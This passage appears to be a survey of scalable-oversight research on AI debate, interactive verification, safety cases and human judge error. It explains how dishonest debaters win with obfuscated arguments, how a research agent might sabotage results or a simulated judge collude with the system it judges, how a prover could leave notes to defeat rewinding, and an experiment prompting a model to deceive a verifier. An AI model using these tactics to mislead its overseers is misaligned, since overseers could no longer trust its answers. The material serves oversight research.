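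The judge in their experiment with handwritten digits was an image classifier, and it was also fixed. They avoided training it together with the debaters because that would have required knowing the right answers during the game, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Besides the judge that saw six pixels, they tested a weaker one that saw four.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar may change the lie | Honest player wins, liar must name the lie first |
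|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Going from six pixels to four lowered the honest player's win rate by about 15 percentage points when the liar could change the lie, but by fewer than four when the liar had to commit to it. The judge's accuracy on random pixels is therefore a poor guide to the result of a debate, because how far a liar can exploit the judge's mistakes depends on the rules. These mistakes were visible in the experiment because each image had a true label that did not depend on the judge. The theorem has no such label, since the correct answer is whatever optimal play in front of H produces.

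### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. The judges had to pass a test of attention and critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but still needed the debaters' help. At first, dishonest debaters did well by avoiding precise answers or changing the meaning of a word partway through. The researchers changed the rules to stop this. For example, a debater could have an ambiguous statement clarified by one of the opponent's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. One dishonest tactic still worked under the new rules.

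Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody knows. The honest debater says that it has factors, and cites a test that can show this without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has none. She picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but he can't reliably tell which, since that would let him factor the number. Whichever claim he disputes, she divides that range again, and the small range that the judge finally checks almost certainly contains no factor.

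Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge might see that searching for factors is much harder than checking a proof that the test works. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would support her answer but has about an even chance of being true if her answer is false. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends each statement in the same way. In Barnes and Christiano's formal-logic version, each level doubles the number of leaves, the statements at the bottom of the argument, and exactly one leaf is false. After 20 levels, there are about a million leaves, and neither debater knows which is false.

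The dishonest debater can therefore win without any mistake by the judge, who looks at a true leaf and correctly says it is true. An analyst could test her on a thousand leaves from such trees and find no mistakes, which would put the flaw rate q from the first section at zero. Better judges or a majority vote would not help. Scoring whole debates against known answers would show that something was wrong, but not that the cause was the honest debater's inability to find the false leaf.

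The judge also cannot distrust all long arguments in which every step matters, because honest ones can look the same. Barnes and Christiano give two examples of honest physics arguments, each with around 30 claims and less than half the tree written out. The two debaters disagreed by at most a few percentage points on claims at the ends of the branches, for example 96% against nearly 100%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

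A reader suggested that the honest debater could object that the whole argument is of a suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert may suspect it only because they have worked through many physics problems and this way of setting up a problem feels messy to them, and that a layperson cannot check that feeling in a debate.

These *obfuscated arguments* do not contradict the PSPACE theorem, because a Bob with unlimited computing power would find the false leaf. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, one can trust only conclusions in a smaller class called MA, roughly those whose whole supporting argument is short enough for a debater to write out. They believed that the tactic worked for every physics question they had studied, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They expected iterated amplification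 to have the same problem, since a team may divide a question into parts that the model cannot answer.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits debate to arguments that a debater can write out. With this restriction, an honest debater with a realistic amount of computing power can win even if the opponent has unlimited power. The debate is *doubly efficient* because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less.

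The task is a procedure of T steps, some of which require a human judgment, such as deciding whether a passage in a contract is acceptable. The theory models these judgments as answers from a *human oracle*, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. In the simplest protocol, debater A carries out the procedure and writes down every step. Debater B names one step that he believes is wrong, and a simple program, the verifier, checks only that step. If the step requires a human judgment, the verifier asks the oracle. B can find an error by going through the steps himself, which takes about as much work as A did. Since A has written out the whole argument, she can't hide a flaw in a part that nobody has worked out. The verifier needs the same number of human judgments however large T is.

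People do not always give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities. In their example, a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. A leaves one out and states that a person would see such a flaw with probability 3/4. If B objects, human raters look at the study, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. A is therefore rewarded for predicting the raters correctly, whether or not the study has the flaw.

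Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long procedure. The proof therefore assumes that if the probability of every human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by less than Kδ. If K does not grow with T, the number of human judgments doesn't either, and the honest side wins at least three times out of five. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure. Even so, with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require roughly 20 million human judgments to settle a single disputed step. The proof was meant to show how the number of judgments grows, and its constants don't indicate how many a working system would need.

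Both debaters also have to predict human answers accurately. During training they rely on their own predictions, and only the verifier asks real people. Once the model is in use, nobody asks people, and users accept A's answer unless B points out a flaw.

The main drawback is that A must write out the argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short. The debaters would then once again have to explore only part of the tree, and a dishonest debater could hide a flaw in the rest.

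### Probabilities instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem by asking Bob only to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, which is easier than finding the false one.

1. Alice, the *prover*, states an answer, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that it is "yes". Alice gets a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability matches her answer.
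2. Alice divides the question into q subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim.
4. If she names the right direction, she earns a reward in proportion to the size of Bob's error. If she names the wrong one, she loses the same amount. Until the last round, the error is the gap between Bob's probability for a claim and the probability that follows from his estimates for its parts. In the last round, the human oracle's answer replaces those estimates.

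Suppose Alice defends a false claim by dividing it into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim at random, it is probably true, so Bob's estimate was too low, but only by ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, he is off by about one point. She can therefore earn little by challenging his estimates. She is also unlikely to get the first reward, because he gave her original claim a low probability.

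The theorem extends this to every strategy Alice might use: for each one, there is a Bob whose estimates she can, on average, distinguish from the truth only slightly. Bob finds these estimates by repeatedly running Alice's own strategy and correcting his probabilities wherever she would have gained from them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe his effort as comparable to hers, but this holds only for small q. The bound on his computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee is also an average over questions drawn from a fixed distribution, so Alice might still profit from a false answer to some rare question. Doubly-efficient debate's guarantee covers every question.

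An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she knows the correct answer to every subclaim and her division of the problem is *stable*. A division is stable if, for some fixed number ρ, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. Reversing a quarter of the favourable studies removes the majority. If these are picked at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being reversed and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims, reversing one at random defeats it, so ρ is 10.

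A large ρ makes an honest win harder to detect. Alice's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With five levels, that is about 1/4,000 when ρ is 4 and 1/1,000,000 when ρ is 10. Bob has to be very precise to keep a dishonest Alice's payoff below such a small amount, and the bound on his computation grows with the square of the precision.

The stability requirement therefore excludes many honest arguments of the kind Barnes and Christiano described, in which any single error could invalidate the conclusion. The protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. A developer would lose some correct answers but would avoid rewarding obfuscated arguments.

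If Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can, the theorem implies that she will answer almost all questions correctly, provided the two conditions almost always hold. Developers could tell from her average payoff whether training had got that far. A revision dated July 2026 changed the published conditions to correct an error in the main theorem, which came from defining stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error.

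### One prover instead of two

Cryptographers know how a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. But the standard proof relies on an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has such a description of human judgment. The theorem no longer holds when the computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. Theorists therefore added a second debater, but this requires assuming that one of the two argues for the truth and is as capable as the other.

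In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) find cases in which one prover is enough. A single prover cannot handle every computation, because if one wrong answer among a million could change the result, the verifier would have to check them all. They therefore study *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. In their most efficient protocol for such computations, the prover first commits to a full list of questions and answers and proves that the claimed result follows from it. The verifier then picks some entries at random and asks the oracle about them. To reach a false result, the prover has to misreport more than a fraction ε of the answers. If ε is 1%, 300 random checks miss all the false entries less than 5% of the time. The commitment depends on cryptography, so this version protects only against provers with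 limited computing power.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids cryptography by relying on a developer's ability to save an AI system's state and restore it later. The verifier asks a question, returns the prover to the earlier state, and asks another. The prover has no memory of the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to that question. The guarantee fails if the prover can leave notes in storage that the verifier does not also restore, which matters for AI agents that can write files.

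Both protocols remove the need for a truthful debater but still define correctness by the oracle's answers. The correct result is the one the computation gives with those answers, and a false entry is one that differs from the answer the oracle would give. Chen and colleagues mention human error as a reason to want robust computations, which would tolerate a few mistakes by the people who answer. They suggest making computations robust by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people. A vote would not correct a shared false belief, though, and such a belief could affect far more than a fraction ε of the answers.

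In an experiment, Guan and colleagues treated the oracle as correct. Their oracle was the same kind of digit classifier that had judged the 2018 debates. On computations that called the classifier up to 67 million times, the verifier needed a median of about 76 calls. For the largest computations, it took an eighth of the time that running them directly would have taken. Misread digits counted as errors in 2018, when the researchers compared the classifier's verdicts with the true digits, but not in the 2026 experiment, where the verifier checked only whether the result followed from the classifier's readings. A follow-up, *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026), also treats robust computations, with proofs that require no exchange of questions and answers.

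### What a fixed judge gains and loses

The strongest reason to hold the judge fixed is that the guarantee then covers strategies nobody has thought of. In doubly-efficient debate, it holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, so it still holds when a stronger model appears, unlike an error rate measured with last year's assistants. The analysis also requires only people's answers to narrow questions, not a theory of what persuades them or which biases they have. Other researchers can check the reasoning line by line, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had a computer verify a version of their main theorem on random oracles. The analysis can also explain a failure like obfuscation, in which the judge answers every question correctly and so makes no errors to measure.

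Taking the judge as given is a problem when she is consistently wrong. Suppose the vacation judge from the first section believes that travellers to Bali don't need a passport. The procedure is to ask her which trips are possible and then recommend the warmest. If she is the oracle, debater A follows the procedure correctly by reporting her belief and recommending Bali. Debater B objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The verifier asks the judge, she answers that no passport is needed, and B loses. The theorem therefore guarantees that A can win with the wrong recommendation against *every* opponent.

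Irving and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2018. People tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, and a debater who tries to correct a false belief may need a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving later identified where the proofs exclude this problem by assumption. They start from a procedure that would give a safe answer if someone ran all of it with the human oracle, and show only that a debate can skip most of the steps. If people are systematically wrong about some questions, the procedure itself has to avoid relying on their answers. For Bali, it could have someone look up the entry rules instead of asking the judge what she believes. Irving called this "a lot to ask", since whoever designs the procedure may not know which beliefs are false. *Human-LLM Deliberation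 as Interactive Proof* also notes that these analyses treat human judgments as defining what is correct, and its own model allows the person to make mistakes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left this as an open problem in their 2023 paper, asking whether debate could still work if the oracle gave wrong answers to a limited set of questions, either arbitrary or chosen at random. A shared belief about passports is closer to the arbitrary case, because it affects every question on one topic.

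## Adding a bound on human error to debate and to interactive checking

The debate proofs define the right answer as what the human oracle would say. To show that a trained system is safe, a developer must therefore also argue that people are right often enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines what the complete argument might look like as a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting.

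Their example is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it, and might sabotage the work by producing false results. The agent runs in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. They train the agent with prover-estimator debate and keep training it while it is in use. To show that this is safe, they would have to defend four claims:

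1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by playing differently.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a limit ε during use, because training continues.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Human judgment enters through the second claim. Nobody can check the system's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with the answers of an imaginary procedure, M, that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every path. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true. The debate proofs concern the match between debate and M. For M's answers to be mostly true, its structure must lead to the truth, small changes in its inputs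 must not change its answers, and its judges must be accurate.

The judge used in training is a model that simulates people, so its accuracy requires that people make few systematic errors about the world and that the model make few in predicting their judgments. If people misjudge 1% of questions and the model misrepresents them on another 1%, up to 2% of its judgments are wrong. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training.

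Buhl and colleagues suggest gathering evidence about people from trial debates in a field such as mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. They note that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can check, that people may have biases nobody knows to look for, and that it is unclear how low the error has to be. The simulated judge could also deliberately misrepresent people, perhaps in collusion with the system it judges. The sketch covers only questions about AI research that involve no value judgments, where moral and emotional biases should matter less, but they still expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts.

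An inaccurate judge would weaken the other claims too. For the first claim, developers need evidence that the debaters have not avoided strategies that would earn a high reward. Nobody yet knows how to get that evidence, and even thorough exploration would not help if the judge's errors made the reward a bad one. For the third claim, continued training relies on the same kind of judge and so repeats its systematic errors. The agent's final paper must also win several debates in a row before anyone uses it, but a false claim that the judge accepts 99% of the time would survive ten debates about 90% of the time.

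In their first three claims, Buhl and colleagues limit how often the system is wrong, which is an overseer-centred analysis. In the fourth, they assume that the system uses every remaining error to do as much harm as possible, as an assistant-centred analysis would. The agent's isolation and regular resets are meant to keep even that harm acceptable.

Accurate judges are not sufficient either. If a debater changes the meaning of a word between subclaims, as some did in Barnes and Christiano's debates, the conclusion can be false even if a judge who sees only one subclaim rules on it correctly. Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate does not prevent this.

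*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from how safety-critical industries use them. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify deploying a finished system. Applying the engineers' practice to human error would mean retesting the judges whenever the questions they face change.

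### Letting one debater overwrite answers

Buhl and colleagues suggested that debaters might be allowed to block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, developed a version of this idea in a 2025 post for UK AISI. He starts from a procedure that would be safe if the human oracle, H, made no errors, or only random ones, but is unsafe with real people. He then assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions H gets wrong.

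Alice argues for a statement and Bob argues against it. Bob also chooses a classifier R, a rule that marks some questions as rejected. Whenever the debate puts a rejected question to H, Bob may replace the answer with anything he likes. He may reject only a small share of questions:

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

Irving states that when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win at equilibrium if and only if she has an argument robust to errors on an ε-fraction of questions.

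This helps when Alice's statement is false and her case depends on answers that people get wrong. By assumption, those answers all lie within an ε-fraction of the questions, so Bob can reject exactly those questions and supply the right answers. Alice then faces an oracle without errors, for which the original procedure was already safe. In the vacation example, Bob rejects questions about Bali's entry rules and corrects the judge's false belief about passports, so Alice can no longer win by recommending Bali.

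But Bob may be dishonest. If Alice correctly recommends Alaska, he can reject questions about entry to Alaska and claim that this traveller can't get in there either. Alice must then find support that does not depend on those questions, so letting Bob reject questions protects against false claims but also makes true ones harder to defend.

Suppose μ gives equal weight to 10,000 questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's conclusion needs three particular answers, he changes one and she loses. Suppose instead her conclusion is that most of 101 studies found that a drug works. If people would read 80 of them as favourable, Bob can lower the count only to 70, and she wins. If they would read 58 as favourable, he can lower it to 48, and she loses.

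This resembles the robustness that Chen and colleagues require for their single-prover protocols, but they allow changes to a small fraction of the answers a computation uses, whereas Irving's limit applies across everything drawn from μ. Bob can therefore concentrate all the errors it permits on the few questions that matter in one debate.

### Which questions count towards ε

An error rate is defined only relative to a distribution of questions, and Irving describes two candidates. A *natural* distribution might consist of the questions people normally receive. The *induced* distribution consists of the questions people are asked at the end of debates, once the debaters have learned to play well.

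Suppose people misjudge 0.1% of ordinary questions, and trained debaters draw half of their questions from that 0.1%. People then misjudge half of the debaters' questions, though their error rate on ordinary questions is still 0.1%. In general, if the error rate on ordinary questions is ε and debaters ask no question more than c times as often as it normally comes up, the error rate in debates is at most cε. Here c is 500, because the debaters ask the misjudged questions 500 times as often as they normally come up. A debater who is rewarded for winning has a reason to increase c further.

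The limit on Bob must apply to the same distribution of questions on which human error was measured. Suppose developers measure an error rate of 0.1% on ordinary questions but apply the limit to the questions asked in debates. If 500 of 1,000 debate queries are answered wrongly, Bob may overwrite only one answer. If they apply the limit to ordinary questions instead, he may overwrite all 500, because those questions make up only 0.1% of what people normally face. This blocks the false claims, but an honest Alice whose subject lies in the same region can't use any of her answers there.

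Developers can observe the induced distribution by watching the trained debaters, but further training may change it and make earlier measurements of human error out of date. They may not know the natural distribution at all. Irving stresses that the bound on human error remains an assumption for both distributions.

### Bob's saved copy

Bob has to choose his classifier before the debate. If he could decide as he went along, he would wait for the question that hurt him most and reject it. The limit would almost never stop him, because a single debate includes very few questions. But a classifier that covers every possible question is far too large to write down, so Irving uses a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, as the classifier.

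1. The debaters receive the question under dispute.
2. The developers save Bob's state at that moment. This copy is Cliff.
3. When the debate reaches a question for H, they ask Cliff whether to reject it, then return him to his saved state so that he cannot adapt to earlier queries.
4. They draw test questions from μ and confirm that Cliff does not reject too many.
5. Alice and Bob hold the debate, and Bob sets the answer whenever Cliff rejects a question. Both know what Cliff will do.

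The test in step 4 needs no human answers, since it only measures how often Cliff rejects. If ε is 0.1%, Cliff should reject about ten of 10,000 test questions if he rejects at the maximum allowed rate, and about twenty if he rejects at twice that rate. Developers would need at least 10,000 questions to distinguish the two cases with any confidence. They would also need a way to draw questions from μ.

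Irving regards the device as incomplete. Cliff has to know which questions to reject before he sees Alice's argument, so he must have thought through a great deal in advance. It might help to construct Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but questions in different branches can overlap. The passport rule might come up both in discussing whether the trip is possible and in discussing its cost. Developers therefore cannot simply divide Bob's allowance among the branches, and Irving did not know what to do instead.

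The equilibrium result also assumes unlimited computing power. A realistic Bob can reject only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently, and people's errors may not form such a set. Irving suspected that a useful guarantee would survive this restriction, but he was not confident.

### Dai's objections to ε

It was Wei Dai who objected, in the comments on UK AISI's post, that nobody can measure ε without known answers to compare with.

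Irving replied that more resources sometimes produce more accurate answers. Developers could give the same questions to a team with more expertise and time, and if they also knew μ, which he said is hard to determine, they would learn something about ε. Suppose the team disagrees with ordinary judges on 2% of the questions and is right each time. If the team and the judges make the same mistake on another 1%, the judges' true error rate is 3%, but the comparison shows only 2%. The method therefore misses mistaken beliefs that everyone shares, which are a large part of the reason for wanting the bound.

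He also suggested choosing ε for competitiveness instead of safety. Developers would raise it until debate stopped making progress on the task they cared about, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing" but expected to need the same approach for other safety parameters. This tuning would measure how much human error the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but not how much error people actually make. If progress stops at 0.5%, developers will settle on a value just below that. If people are wrong on 1% of questions, the guarantee will then not apply, and developers will not be able to tell this from the tuning.

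Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive the overwriting. He imagined a debate about whether a computer program, T, eventually stops, with H replaced by an oracle that can tell whether any program does. If μ is uniform over programs, Bob can overwrite the answers about T and every program relevant to it, since these are a tiny fraction of all programs. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle, so even a perfect oracle hardly helps her. Dai was unsure how well the analogy carried over to people. He also noted that it assumes Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question, as happens when Cliff is a copy of Bob saved at that point.

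The analogy seems most worrying for specialised work. Questions about one AI training method surely make up far less than 0.1% of the questions people normally face, so Bob could overwrite every answer that bears on a debate about it. If μ covered only AI research, he could overwrite fewer of the relevant answers, and an honest Alice would have a better chance. Developers would then have to measure how often people are wrong about AI research, where correct answers are harder to find than for everyday questions. In its research agenda, UK AISI plans to use empirical work in fields such as cognitive science to fill gaps that its theoretical guarantees leave open, such as human input.

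### When the person does the checking

In the protocols discussed so far, people answer questions and a program applies the rules. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc, makes the person the verifier. A language model makes a claim, and the person checks details of it and may make mistakes. The claim is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks, so human error has a clear meaning even without an oracle to define the right answer.

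The main example is a conference organiser who checks a model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. She lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two overlapping sessions, then draws one at random and compares the relevant entries with the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a correct check finds a problem with probability at least 1/J. She accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if a check fails or her budget of checks runs out first.

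Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems. First, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most a chosen level δ, whatever the model does and however it adapts to earlier questions. Second, the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the checks needed, of the probability that the model responds adequately and the probability that the person carries out the check correctly. Neither theorem assumes independent rounds.

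A check of matrix multiplication makes a convenient example. A model claims that C is the product of two matrices, A and B. The person picks a random column x of zeros and ones, works out A(Bx) and Cx, and compares them. If C is wrong, the two results still agree at most half the time. Call this probability q = 0.5, and suppose the person carries out each check correctly with probability c = 0.98. A check is certain to count against a false claim only if the person does it correctly *and* it exposes the error, which happens at least 0.98 × 0.5 = 49% of the time. The bound on a false claim passing is therefore

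1 − c(1 − q) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51.

This allows for the worst case, in which every botched check passes.

Each pass multiplies a running evidence score, which starts at 1, by 1/0.51, or about 1.96. A failure sets it to zero. For a false claim, the expected score never rises, because the chance of a pass is at most 0.51. A score like this reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, so a person who accepts only at 20 or above accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time. After four passes the score is 14.8, and after five it is 29, so she needs five. Stricter targets need more checks:

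| Highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim | Checks needed | Bound on accepting a false claim | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 7 | 0.9% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 0.06% | 80% |

The last column assumes that the model always responds adequately. If it does so only 99% of the time, the figure for five checks falls to 86%. A single mistake by the person can cause a true claim to be rejected, so a longer review catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones.

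The trade-off becomes much worse when each check covers little. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a person who is right on 90% of checks, Zhang and colleagues calculate that meeting a 5% target takes more than 300 passes. Their example allows only 20 checks, and even if it allowed more than 300, the person would have so many chances to make a mistake that the guarantee for a true claim would be close to zero.

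The organiser may also want to follow up something suspicious instead of drawing at random. The first theorem still applies if she fixes in advance the probability of using a check with a known chance of finding an error. If she uses the matrix check half the time and her other questions catch nothing, the bound on the probability that a false claim passes one round rises from 0.51 to 0.755. She would then need 11 passes instead of five.

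Small checks can still be better than one large one. Zhang and colleagues compare the matrix check with multiplying the matrices in full, which would expose any error if done correctly. They assume that a person putting in the same total effort gets the full multiplication right about 94% of the time, so a false claim could get through up to 6.2% of the time, which is above a 5% target. Five random checks lower that bound to 3.3% and still accept a true claim at least 91% of the time. But this result depends on how demanding they assume each task to be. When they halve the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, it also meets the targets for both false and true claims.

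The 98% figure is hard to justify because it has to hold after every possible conversation and for every response the model might give. Suppose an organiser gets only 2% of checks wrong on average, but always misreads sessions listed in another time zone. A model can put the schedule's only conflict in one of those sessions, and every check will then pass, no matter how many she makes. Zhang and colleagues state that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks is no evidence for the bound they need. Their first theorem protects against any strategy for answering questions, but only if the person has no blind spot of this kind.

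The guarantee also covers only one fixed claim at a time. If a model revises a rejected answer, a new review begins, and the theorems do not limit the total error over repeated attempts. If each false claim has a 5% chance of being accepted, at least one of 20 independent attempts would be accepted 64% of the time. The search effort discussed in the first section therefore matters again, this time across whole reviews.

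Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a language model, rather than a person, played the verifier. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and the verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 12 of them. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was smaller and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, an increase that could be due to chance. Haiku had no prescribed checks and no evidence score, so these rates are not evidence about whether the theorems' assumptions hold. They also cover only two ways of deceiving the verifier.

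### Questions, checks and scores

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) limit human or machine error in another way. Several weak overseers each score an action that a stronger agent proposes and a safe default, such as doing nothing. The action's penalty is the sum, over all overseers, of the absolute difference between their two scores, and the system weighs this penalty against the action's usefulness. If overseer i's scores are each off by at most σᵢ, the penalty is off by at most 2σ, where σ is the sum of the σᵢ, because each difference involves two scores. Suppose ten overseers score from 0 to 1 and each score is off by at most 0.02. The penalty can then be off by at most 0.4, so a harmful action that perfect overseers would penalise by 1 still gets at least 0.6. Giving the penalty two thirds more weight makes up for the loss. If each score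 can be off by 0.05, the error can cancel the penalty entirely, and no weight is sure to stop the action. The result therefore requires the ideal penalty for every harmful action to exceed 2σ.

The three kinds of bound treat a systematic error differently, as the vacation judge's false belief about passports shows.

| What the bound limits | Does it allow the judge's false belief? | Evidence needed |
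|---|---|---|
| The fraction of questions people get wrong (Irving) | Yes, if such questions are rare enough under μ | Trusted answers to a sample of questions from μ |
| The chance of botching any one check (Zhang and colleagues) | No, if the check depends on this belief, because she will get it wrong every time | Trials of each kind of check, with someone trying to confuse the person |
| The largest error in any score (Overman and Bayati) | Only if it changes her score very little | A reason why no score can be further off |

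Developers can use ordinary sampling to bound the fraction of questions that humans get wrong, if they have trusted answers and know μ. To support an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, they would need about 3,000 sampled questions without a mistake. The bound doesn't identify which questions humans get wrong, so a debater can still look for them, which is why Irving has to give Bob the power to overwrite.

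A 98% success rate on checks looks easier to establish, because about 150 flawless trials give the same confidence, but those trials support only an average over the conditions tested. Researchers would have to repeat them with tired people, after long conversations, and with responses designed to make the check difficult. Even then, they could not test every possible conversation, so they would also need to understand why people make mistakes on the check.

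Sampling is least useful for bounding the largest score error. If 3,000 sampled scores are all within 0.02 of the ideal, developers can conclude that few scores are further off, but an agent that searches for an action the overseers misjudge may still find one. Overman and Bayati's condition needs a limit that holds for every action. A score between 0 and 1 can't be off by more than 1, but that limit is too loose, because with ten overseers it makes 2σ equal to 20, while the largest possible penalty is 10.

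## Experiments on how human and AI judges go wrong

Proofs about debate rely on assumptions about people that can't be proved mathematically, such as Irving's limit ε on the share of questions they get wrong. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that researchers should study people directly and could do so without waiting for better AI systems. People can play the debaters as well as the judge, as they did in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates. Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to help design such studies because most safety researchers know machine learning but have little training in experiments on human reasoning.

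Irving and Askell called for tests of the hypothesis that the best play in debate, meaning whatever the judge finds most convincing, leads to true and useful answers. They expected debate to amplify what the judge brings to it. A biased judge who corrects herself when a debater points out her bias could end up judging fairly. A judge with strong *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, might accept misleading evidence and then reject every argument against it, so a debater's best strategy could be malicious. Debate would then fail for judges below the threshold of ability that Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018, though Irving and Askell called this only an intuition.

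UK AISI now asks cognitive scientists a longer list of questions through its Alignment Project. It asks whether developers should give more weight to confident judges, pool several judgments, or let judges talk to each other before deciding. It also asks how much time a judge should take, and whether people ignore an AI assistant's help or follow it uncritically. UK AISI also wants researchers to run debate protocols with people. One candidate is Barnes and Christiano's rule for clarifying ambiguous statements, because later experiments with people left it out. Another is prover-estimator debate, because UK AISI knew of no empirical test of it.

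### Trusting a model that is usually right

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation than oversight: people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

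Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and a model gets 70% right both on those and on the rest. Together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%, which is better than either alone. But she has corrected the model only where she already knew the answer. Once the model knows everything she knows, she adds nothing, and that is the situation developers want scalable oversight for.

The transcripts fit this explanation. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in a replication with a stronger model. They found no such pattern on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that participants had no time to read, where prior knowledge could not help. The evidence is indirect, because hard questions also lead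 to longer conversations, and Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may account for some of the gains.

They then ran two experiments of their own. In the preliminary one, 192 people each talked with GPT-3.5 and then answered four difficult two-choice questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people who consulted it were right 69% of the time. Other participants, who also read the model's arguments for both answers, were right 73% of the time, which was not reliably different from the model alone.

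The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they estimated how likely each of two answers was, saw GPT-4's answer, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research into its answer.

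The guidance did not help. People who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly and people without it answered 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 had answered 75% correctly, so anyone who accepted all its answers without research would have done at least as well as either group. Experts who reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

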